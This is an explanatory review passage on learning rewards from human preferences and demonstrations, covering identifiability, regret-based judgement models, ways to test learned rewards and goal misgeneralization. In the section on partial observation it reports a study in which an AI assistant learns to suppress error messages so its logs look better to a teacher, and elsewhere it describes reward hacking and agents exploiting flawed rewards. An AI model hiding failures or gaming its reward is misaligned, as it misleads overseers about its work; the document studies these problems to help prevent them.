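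*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues found that irrelevant features, mistakes in the teacher's answers and an incomplete view of the situation can make it worse. They also observed that training on a confused reward leads the agent into situations that are unlike those in the clips and that have a high predicted reward but a low true reward. In the kitchen, the agent might cover the table with blue books because they are easier to grip than cups.

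### What unlimited answers leave open

More varied questions would solve the problem of the blue cups. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied what remains unknown after the teacher has answered every possible question any number of times. A reward function is partially identifiable if the answers narrow it down to a group of functions but can't single one out. The size of the group depends on what the teacher compares:

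| What the teacher compares | What no answer can reveal | When this does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry mistakes | The reward for impossible events | When those events become possible |
| Whole episodes, with Bradley-Terry mistakes | The reward for events the agent can't reach, and potential-based bonuses whose potential is the same at every starting point | When the agent can reach those events (the bonuses are harmless) |
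| Clips of any length, without mistakes | The reward for impossible events and, in some worlds, the sizes of rewards beyond their order | When the agent has to weigh risks |

Feedback on clips of any length reveals so much because the teacher can compare a single step with an empty clip, whose total reward is zero. The step's reward can then be calculated directly from how often she prefers it.

A teacher who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Suppose a robot can leave a cup on the floor, for a reward of 0, or toss it at the table. Half the tosses smash the cup, for a reward of −1, and the other half land it safely. The robot doesn't know whether a safe landing earns 1.1 or 0.9. Tossing is worth 0.05 on average if it earns 1.1 and −0.05 if it earns 0.9, so the robot should toss only in the first case. A teacher who never errs ranks the landed cup first and the smashed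 cup last in both cases, so her answers can't show which is true. A teacher who errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts prefers the landed cup to the cup on the floor 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so with enough answers the robot could tell them apart.

This example adapts one from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). It works only if people err at exactly the rates in the formula, and Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on this assumption. We can't infer the size of a reward from errors a person makes because she is tired.

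Researchers usually compare clips of equal length, but these comparisons can't reveal a constant added to the reward for each step, even when that constant changes the best policy. Suppose the true reward is −1 for every step until the cup is on the table, which ends the episode. Adding 2 to the reward for each step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But the agent now earns +1 for every step it delays, so its best policy is never to put the cup down. Knox and colleagues point out that many researchers give every episode the same length, which avoids the problem. Another remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode has ended, with the reward there fixed at 0. If the episode ends after the first step of one three-step clip but continues throughout another, adding 2 per step raises the first total by 2 and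 the second by 6, so the teacher's choices can reveal the change.

### When the world changes

If cups in the simulator can't break, the teacher never sees a clip of one breaking, so their comparisons don't constrain the reward for breaking a cup. This is harmless in the simulator. But a physical robot trained with the same reward model could break a cup, and the model's score for that would depend on how the network happens to generalise.

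Demonstrations leave a larger gap in what an agent can learn about the teacher's intention. Suppose a cup slid across a table is equally likely to stay upright or tip over. Sliding it is then worth 0 on average, whether the reward is 1 for an upright cup and −1 for a tipped one or the reverse. A demonstrator who wanted tipped cups would therefore slide them just as often as one who wanted upright cups. On a different table, where cups stay upright 90% of the time, sliding is worth 0.8 under the first reward and −0.8 under the second.

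Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a change in the world alters the probabilities of an action's outcomes, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly could give that action any average reward in the new world. The proof assumes the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action and the situation. Comparisons don't have this weakness, because the teacher can compare an upright cup with a tipped one.

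### Judging the outcome or the decision

Most programs that learn from clips assume that the teacher prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

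where V\* is the return that the best policy would get from that point on. The teacher's probability of preferring clip A to clip B is then σ(regret of B − regret of A). When chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues adjust the formula so that a good decision with an unlucky result still has no regret.

Suppose a robot starts five steps from the table and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. In clip A it takes two steps towards the table, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts a 50% chance that the teacher will prefer A. But clip A ends three steps from the table, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula predicts a 98% chance that she will prefer A, which seems much closer to what a person would do.

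To test the two formulas, the researchers taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep and paid a small amount for each move. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured each formula's average loss, the penalty that programs minimise when they fit a reward model. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the total-reward formula and 0.57 for the regret formula, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people gave. The regret formula therefore fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well.

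The choice of formula mattered most when there were few answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, programs that assumed regret found nearly perfect behaviour more often than programs that assumed total reward. With about 180 or more, both kinds always found it, though those that assumed regret usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward formula. Without those pairs, it did worse than random behaviour.

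However, the participants had learned the reward as amounts of money before they judged anything, so the experiment shows how people apply a goal they have been taught, which may differ from how they express one of their own. The regret formula also assumes that a teacher can recognise the best behaviour, which a beginner may not be able to do.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that if people judge by regret, a program that uses the usual formula learns each action's advantage over the best policy, not a reward. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. COACH instead assumes that feedback measures the advantage over the agent's current policy.

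Mistaking advantages for rewards can be surprisingly harmless. If the advantages are exact, the agent is penalized whenever it departs from the best action, so its best policies are the same as under the true reward. It also learns faster, because each action's score already reflects its later consequences. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the usual formula has worked so well despite fitting people's judgements poorly.

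However, a program learns advantages only approximately. In the example with the table, a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2. Comparisons of equally long clips would come out the same if the scores were 1.5 and −0.5. With those scores, stepping forward and then back earns 1 point, so an agent that adds up the scores will do it forever. If the scores are instead −0.5 and −2.5, every loop loses points, and the agent will try to end the episode even in a task where it should keep going.

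Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs with simulated teachers in small grid worlds. They compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that chose the action with the highest score. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive total and whether the task called for ending the episode. Including clips that continued past the end of an episode brought the best action's score closer to 0.

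Choosing the highest-scoring action avoids the loops and requires no further training. But like TAMER's predictions, the learned advantages may be wrong once someone moves the table.

### When the teacher sees only part of the scene

OpenAI's simulated hand could fool people by only appearing to grasp a ball because they judged it from one camera. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when a program treats a teacher's answers as if she had seen everything. In their example, the teacher sees only the log of an AI assistant that installs software. The assistant installs a driver, which earns a reward of 1, and then tries to install a second piece of software. Success adds 10. Failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides it by suppressing error messages.

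Suppose half the attempts fail. An assistant that shows its errors earns 11 when it succeeds and −4 when it fails, for an average of 3.5. One that hides them earns 11 or −5, for an average of 3.0, so showing errors is better. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, which is worth 1. If the teacher considers the two explanations equally likely, she values that log at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. Hiding errors then appears to earn an average of (11 − 2) / 2 = 4.5, more than the 3.5 for showing them, so the assistant learns to hide them.

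This teacher isn't especially naive, since she already thinks there is an even chance of concealment. Showing errors would look better to her than hiding them only if she put that chance above five in six. The same calculation would apply to a kitchen robot that could hide a broken cup behind a counter.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In the opposite problem, overjustification, an agent does worse at the task to prove how well it is doing, like a robot that carries every cup past the camera before putting it down. They prove that if the situation fully determines what the teacher sees, and the policy that looks best to her is not the best one, then that policy must involve at least one of these problems.

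One remedy is to include the teacher's viewpoint in the formula, so that the program interprets each answer according to what she probably believed. In four tests with a simulated teacher, the usual method always learned the wrong policy, while the adapted method learned the right one in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. In the test that failed, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors. The answers could therefore reveal only the average reward for success with errors showing and success with errors suppressed. They fit a reward of 10 for both, but they also fit 0 for the first and 20 for the second, and with those rewards the assistant still learns to hide errors.

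If the teacher's answers would be enough to determine the return when her beliefs are known exactly, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complicated scene. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the teacher's expectations for the features she cares about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also explores modelling the evaluator's beliefs.

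### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of a teacher is exact, so it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. Most research on this concerns demonstrations, but learning from comparisons also requires a model of the person who makes them.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, it is possible to construct an imaginary demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the program assumes but whose true reward is far from the one the program infers. This demonstrator is very contrived, because her behaviour departs from the program's assumptions only at the actions that happen to be in the demonstrations.

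They then exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person who already prefers it switch to another. Under the precise version of this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2/c times the average error in the model of the person, so improving the model lowers this limit. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward.

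Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Many players failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The program's estimates became steadily more accurate as the researchers changed its model of the pilot from a nearly perfect flyer to one that flew like these players.

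Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude by contrast that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to comparing reward functions by the distance between their numbers, as Hong and colleagues do, because functions with similar numbers can be very different. For example, rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 per step are numerically close, but the first encourages an agent to delay for ever and the second encourages it to finish at once. The reassuring experiments also had only one unknown number each, such as the position of the landing pad, so they are weak evidence about a neural network that has to learn a whole reward function.

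Some wrong assumptions about a person distort the inferred reward more than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a program that is wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper had no way to judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits, a program without this information will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the program infers the opposite of the true reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person to be roughly rational harmed the inference far more than the person's biases did. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a better one further away. A program that assumes she is roughly rational will underestimate how much she wants the better one.

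### What the proposed remedies fix

Choosing better questions fixes problems like the blue cups. In 2026, Luo and colleagues advised training reward models on examples of robots doing the right thing to the wrong object, which serves the same purpose. Better questions can't reveal the reward for an event that the simulator can't show, but a programmer can sometimes make the event possible, for instance by adding breakable cups.

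Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback leaves less ambiguity than either kind alone when each settles something the other leaves open. But within a single world, most kinds of feedback leave similar gaps, so the researchers suggest collecting feedback in several worlds. Speech could also fill a gap quickly. A teacher who says "any colour will do" rules out the reward for blue objects, provided the program can represent colour as a separate feature.

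When people don't judge as the formula assumes, researchers can try to change how they judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways of doing this. The first gives people the information they need to apply a particular formula. It is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the true reward, which the program is supposed to learn. The second trains people to follow the formula. The third changes the question they answer, and it had significant effects only for particular formulas in particular settings. These methods make answers easier to interpret, but they may also teach people to express something other than what they want.

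For a teacher with a limited view, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing many quick judgements based on partial views with a few more laborious ones based on the whole scene. They also suggest letting her question the agent about what she can't see. That would help only if she could trust and understand the answers, which is itself an unsolved problem.

An agent can also keep several possible reward functions. Suppose it considers "cup on the table" and "blue object on the table" equally likely. Moving a red cup or a blue book to the table has an expected reward of 0.5, while moving a blue cup has an expected reward of 1, so the agent should move the blue cup. If there is no blue cup, it should ask the teacher. Keeping both reward functions stops the agent from acting on a guess when a safer choice is available, but it doesn't reveal any more of the teacher's intention.

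This method works only if the true reward is among the candidates. If the teacher wants only clean cups and no candidate mentions dirt, the agent will confidently put a dirty blue cup on the table. Lang and colleagues leave the design of cautious agents to future research. One difficulty is deciding how cautious an agent should be, since a robot that avoids everything its teacher has never judged will leave the red cups on the floor as well as avoid breaking any.

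## How can a learned reward be tested against the intention?

Nobody can compare a learned reward directly with the teacher's intention, because the intention isn't written down. Every test uses a stand-in for it, such as further judgements from the teacher, a programmer's script or people's reactions to a newly trained agent. The tests that take little effort mostly cover behaviour like that in the recordings, while those that take more effort can cover behaviour that nobody has recorded.

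### Predicting judgements the model hasn't seen

The usual test is to set aside some of the teacher's judgements before training and count how many the trained model predicts. The model has failed if the count is low, but a high count shows only that it predicts her judgements well for the kind of behaviour she judged.

Suppose a robot can behave in 1,000 ways, each with a true reward between −1 and 1. A reward model scores 990 of them correctly but scores the other ten at 2, when their true reward is −1. The model is 99% accurate and ranks at least 98% of pairs correctly, yet an agent that picks the highest-scoring behaviour will always choose one of those ten.

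*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much regret an agent could have after maximising a learned reward with a given average error over a fixed distribution of data. If every action in every situation has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but the rarer an action is, the smaller the error has to be. In the example, each behaviour makes up a thousandth of the test, so the errors on the chosen behaviour and the best one could add up to 1,000 times the average error. To guarantee a choice within 0.1 of the best, the average error could be at most 0.0001, and this model's is 0.03.

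For any fixed level of error, however, high regret remains possible if some bad policy takes only rare actions, whose combined share of the data is smaller than the error divided by the range of true rewards. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when the agent is penalized for departing from its starting policy. These results prove that a harmful model with a low error can exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

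### Accurate models that trained bad robots

Ordinary training did produce such models in experiments by Tien and colleagues. For each of three simulated tasks, a program that knew the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons, which ruled out human error. The researchers then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
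|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move the tip of an arm to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (spoon food into a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching (scratch a spot on a person's arm) | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More training would not have helped, because the learned rewards scored the bad behaviour higher than the good. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the failing agent 45.0 on average and the successful agent 3.4.

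The failing Reacher arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the model learned to reward speed. The spinning arm moved much faster than anything in the data, so even a small bonus for speed added up to a large score. In the Feeding data, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward the spoon for being less far in front of the mouth, rather than closer to it, so it scored a spoon behind the person's head higher than one that fed them.

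Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, from the model's input helped a great deal in Reacher but not in Feeding, where the model had misused a relevant measurement. In a separate comparison, the researchers hid from the model what happened to the food. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. An agent with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot could do the task without the hidden information, though the model needed it to judge the task.

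Accuracy was a poor guide for choosing among these models. Some that were 99.5% accurate trained worse agents than others that were 98.5% accurate. *RoboReward* (2026), however, found a strong positive correlation between robot reward models' accuracy on held-out recordings and the performance of the agents trained with them. Accuracy may separate poor models from decent ones but be little help in choosing among nearly perfect ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that, for language models, high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even with a reward model that ranks everything correctly, learning can be arbitrarily slow if the model's scores are too close together.

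Researchers can make the held-out test harder by choosing its cases deliberately. In one common test, a robot reward model passes if it scores later frames of a successful demonstration higher than earlier ones, but any score that rises with time will pass. Liang and colleagues instead collected 1,117 videos of physical robots and built comparisons in which the usual signs of success are misleading. In some, the robot makes the right movement without any effect, puts the object in the wrong place, or achieves the goal and then undoes it. In others, the camera misses the spot that would show whether the task succeeded. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out good ones. But their moment-by-moment scores followed the course of the attempt more closely than the state of the task, and no model signalled that the decisive view was missing.

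### Measuring the distance to a scripted reward

In a simulator, researchers can score the same recordings with the learned reward and a scripted reward, then measure how well the scores correlate. This needs no further human judgements, but a good correlation on existing behaviour guarantees little about an agent trained on the learned reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines reward hacking as a case where an imperfect reward correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's behaviour, but an agent trained on the imperfect reward earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

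Raw numbers can also make equivalent rewards look different. Doubling every reward, or adding the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, leaves the best policies unchanged. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both changes, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has three steps:

1. Correct each reward function for potential-based bonuses. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the corrected reward is C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)], where E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A.
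2. Choose a distribution of moves to test, called the coverage distribution, and compute both corrected rewards for each move.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of numbers. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a cup is either on the floor or on the table, all four moves are equally likely, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Reward A is 1 whenever the cup ends a step on the table. Reward B adds potential-based shaping to Reward A, with a potential of 1 for the table. Reward C is 1 whenever the cup changes place.

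| Move | A | B | C | A corrected | B corrected | C corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor to floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Floor to table | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Table to floor | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Table to table | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A and B look different, but their distance is 0. A and C agree on half the moves, which gives a correlation of 0 and a distance of 0.71.

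Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret, even in a world with different rules of movement. The regret is at most 16K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ), where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards. K must be large enough that neither reward's best policy makes any move more than K times as often as that move occurs in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a move that the distribution leaves out, there is no guarantee. Even with full coverage, the limit can be very loose. In a world with 100 states and 5 actions, K can be as high as 50,000, and with γ at 0.9 the limit is then 8 million times the distance times ‖R‖.

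In practice the distance predicted results better than that. In one task, an agent had to steer a point around a wall to a goal. An agent trained on the true reward got a return of −5.2. A reward learned from comparisons was at a distance of 0.07 from the true one, and its agent got −5.6. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents got −27 and −31. When the researchers moved the wall and trained new agents, the one trained on the reward from comparisons still did well, and those trained on the rewards from demonstrations still did badly.

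They also built a reward to make the measure fail. It matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when measured on random moves, yet an agent trained on it scored −30. The ten overrated behaviours showed the same problem. Adding an expert's moves to the random ones improved coverage and raised the distance to 0.40.

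Tien and colleagues found the same dependence on coverage in Feeding. On the data used to learn the reward, a model trained on noisy comparisons was closer to the true reward than one trained on clean comparisons (distances of 0.136 and 0.165). On the behaviour of the trained agents, the model trained on noisy comparisons was farther from the true reward (0.164 and 0.130).

Later work criticises how EPIC handles the world's dynamics. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's first step uses a learned reward to score moves unlike any in its training data, where its scores are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC can limit regret as a share of the returns possible in a given world. EPIC also needs the true reward, which is a larger problem for a teacher. It can show that a learning method works on tasks with a scripted reward,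 but it can't test a learned reward when nobody knows how to script the true one.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's ranking of trajectories. Their trajectory alignment coefficient takes every pair that the person has compared and checks whether the reward function, by its returns, puts the two in the same order:

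coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs ranked in the same order by the reward function and the person, and Q is the number ranked in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In one example from the research, a reward function for a car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4, and so scores higher than a parked car. A person would presumably prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the person's ranking matches the reward function's on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Like EPIC, the coefficient doesn't change when rewards are rescaled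 or potential-based bonuses are added, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of situations.

Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning tested the coefficient by choosing the better of two reward functions for an agent that looks for food and water on a small grid. When they saw only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained a better agent 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficients, they did so 93% of the time and reported less mental effort. But the "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's own score, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people use a ranking but doesn't test whether a person's ranking captures an intention.

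In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had one of the researchers judge pairs of landings in the game Lunar Lander by eye. Eleven other practitioners then adjusted eight reward weights to match 15 of those judgements. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. With six people in one group and five in the other, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. This is a reasonable way to learn a reward, but a high coefficient on the judgements used for training is then no longer a test of that reward.

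The coefficient also depends on which trajectories the person ranks. A random draw of 12 of the 1,000 behaviours would have an 89% chance of missing all ten overrated ones, and the coefficient would then be a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that differ in kind, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

### Training a new agent and having people judge it

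Training an agent on the learned reward is the most direct way to find behaviour that the reward overrates, because the agent searches for high scores. People then have to judge the agent's behaviour, as the setters did in the Playhouse. The reward the agent collects can't replace their judgement. It rises when the agent exploits a flaw, and Cobot's reward fell even though its policy had come to match its users' feedback.

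This test can reject a good reward. Tien and colleagues trained a simulated running robot that succeeded only 33% of the time, but the learned reward scored a competent runner at 816 and this robot at 191. The reward ranked the two correctly, but training had not produced the behavior it favored. The test can also accept a bad reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a teacher who prefers A to B and B to C, and a model that correctly ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent goes to A, so nobody notices the mistake until A is out of reach.

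The test should use a new agent, trained from scratch after the reward model is finished. An agent that learns alongside its reward model may visit only situations where the model is accurate. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that such rewards can fail to train a new agent. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the agents that learned alongside the two bad rewards got returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, while new agents trained on the same rewards got −27 and −31.

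A learned reward also needs to be tested at several stages of training. Karwowski (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that maximising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to a point and then makes it worse. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new agents did nearly as well as possible on three repaired rewards, but on one of these, for managing blood glucose, performance fell when training went on for much longer. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of software that judges robots, suggests having a panel of other reward models score the agent at each stage. An agent that has only learned to satisfy its own reward model should then fail with the panel, unless the panel's models share the same blind spot.

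Luo and colleagues devised a check that researchers can run before any training. Researchers run the untrained policy, sort its attempts into successes, actions on the wrong object and other failures, and score them all with the reward model. If the wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven of those they made the prediction before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But it can find only mistakes that the untrained policy already makes and that somebody has thought to label.

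### Changing the world

If two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the original world, a test there can't separate them, which is the problem of the blue cups, but a test in an altered world can. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that closely matched the true one in its original small grid world but computed something different. In an altered world, it would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of 0.

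An agent can behave badly in a changed world even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that received correct rewards throughout training and still learned the wrong goal. The paper uses "goal" only to describe behaviour that one would expect from something pursuing that goal, and makes no claim about what is inside the network.

The main example uses an agent from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The agent moves through a 3D world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gets a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert program that visited the spheres in the correct order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow the expert and remember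 the route.

The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always went to the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its losses mounted. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. Its input included the rewards it had just received, so it had enough information to notice the problem. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal.

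The agent was never rewarded for following its partner as such, but its training included a side task of predicting where the partner was, which probably made the partner more prominent to it. Visiting the spheres in the right order and following the partner earned the same rewards as long as every partner was an expert. The agent's developers suggest training with a wider range of partners. Shah and colleagues tested this kind of remedy in CoinRun, a game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. Agents trained with the coin there ran to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents go for it wherever it was. Since the researchers designed many of their examples to produce wrong goals, these cases don't show how common the problem is.

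A tester can often tell a wrong reward from a wrong goal by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function. The spinning arm in Reacher got a high score from its learned reward, so that reward was wrong. The agent that followed the misleading partner got negative rewards, so the reward was right and the policy had learned the wrong goal. In the second case, the agent needs more varied practice rather than a corrected reward model.

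### What a convincing test would include

At a minimum, the researchers would freeze the reward model and test it on held-out judgements that include near misses, such as the right cup on the wrong shelf. They would train several new agents from scratch, some for longer than planned. The teacher would judge recordings of these agents mixed with recordings of others, such as imitators, without knowing which agent each one showed. She would need camera angles that the reward model didn't have, and she would note what kinds of failure occurred and how often. The researchers would then repeat this with different colours, positions and companions, and have the reward model score every failure.

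She would also need to see enough recordings. If an agent does something terrible in 1% of its attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 recordings will show none of these failures. About 300 recordings would bring that chance down to 5%.

| Test | Does it need a simulator? |
|---|---|
| Predicting held-out judgements | No, recordings are enough |
| Agreement with a scripted reward | Usually, because the script needs exact positions |
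| EPIC | Usually, because it needs the true reward and a wide range of moves |
| Trajectory alignment coefficient | No, if a person ranks recordings |
| Training new agents for people to judge | Not in principle, but a physical robot is slow to train and can do damage |
| Changing the world | Not for simple changes such as a new cup, but dangerous or very numerous changes need one |

Researchers can also train a policy in a simulator and then test it on a physical robot, as Luo and colleagues did with their drawer-opening policies.

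## What does the human teacher still decide when software judges success?

The Playhouse raters marked more than five million moments by hand. *SIMA 2* (2025), by the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, describes a later agent that also practised in the Playhouse but got its reward from software. People proposed most of its tasks, decided what the software should accept as success, and rated recordings when no program could. Teachers in such a system affect the verdict on every attempt through these choices, even though they may never judge one themselves during training.

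There are two main kinds of software judge. A verification program tests a fixed condition, such as whether a certain message is on the screen. A vision-language model compares images with a written goal and returns a score, a preference or a judgment of whether the agent succeeded. A program can check only conditions that someone has coded, while a model can be given any goal that someone can put into words, though it judges some goals poorly.

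### Tasks from people, verdicts from programs

SIMA 2 sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a human player does. The team built it from a small version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and first trained it to imitate people playing in three research worlds and seven commercial games.

In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, each task consisted of a saved game state, a written instruction and a verification function, a program that checks whether an attempt has succeeded. To collect tasks, the team placed contractors in random game states and asked them to explore and suggest several things a player could do from there. It also ran the verification functions over recordings of human play. Wherever a function returned success, the team created another task that started from a nearby game state. For questions about a scene, people wrote both the question and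 the answer. The team then removed tasks that a person couldn't finish within a time limit.

Someone standing in front of a half-built hut will think of requests that a programmer at a desk might not. But a suggestion could be used at this stage only if a program could check the result, so a request to make the hut look cosy would not have qualified.

The team wrote programs that judge success in the research worlds by reading the positions of objects. Commercial games rarely expose that information, so the programs for those games look for text on the screen, pixel colours, or particular actions by the agent. People still decide what counts as success in these checks, and they can change their minds. Earlier tests passed an attempt as soon as the right text appeared. Many of the new ones require the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some fail an agent that keeps acting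 after it has finished. These changes, along with longer sequences of tasks, lowered the success rate of SIMA 1, the previous agent, even though the agent itself had not changed.

People rated videos of the attempts when a program couldn't easily check a task. They didn't always agree, so the team collected five independent ratings per video. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players on both the human-rated and the automatically checked tasks. The similar gains suggest that SIMA 2 had learned more than how to pass the automatic checks. The comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because SIMA 2 also had a much stronger base model.

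### When a model sets the tasks as well

The team next tried to improve the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had kept out of the agent's earlier training. One Gemini model could propose tasks while the agent played, and another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeated.

The scoring followed a written rubric that covered whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success. People influenced the scores through the rubric's wording, which the team adjusted until the scores matched human preferences between pairs of recordings in a small dataset.

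On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the original agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training, it reached that score on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. However, the model that produced these scores had also supplied the training signal, so the agent may only have learned to fit the rubric better. The team doesn't report how many human preferences it used, how often the final rubric's scores matched them, or any new human ratings of the improved agent.

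A second experiment gives better evidence. Gemini set tasks that would help the agent progress through the game, concentrating on its weaker skills. People then gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions for advancing through the game's technology tree, the order in which players unlock new things to build. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The shelter is evidence of success that doesn't depend on Gemini's rubric, though the experiment followed only one line of progress through one game.

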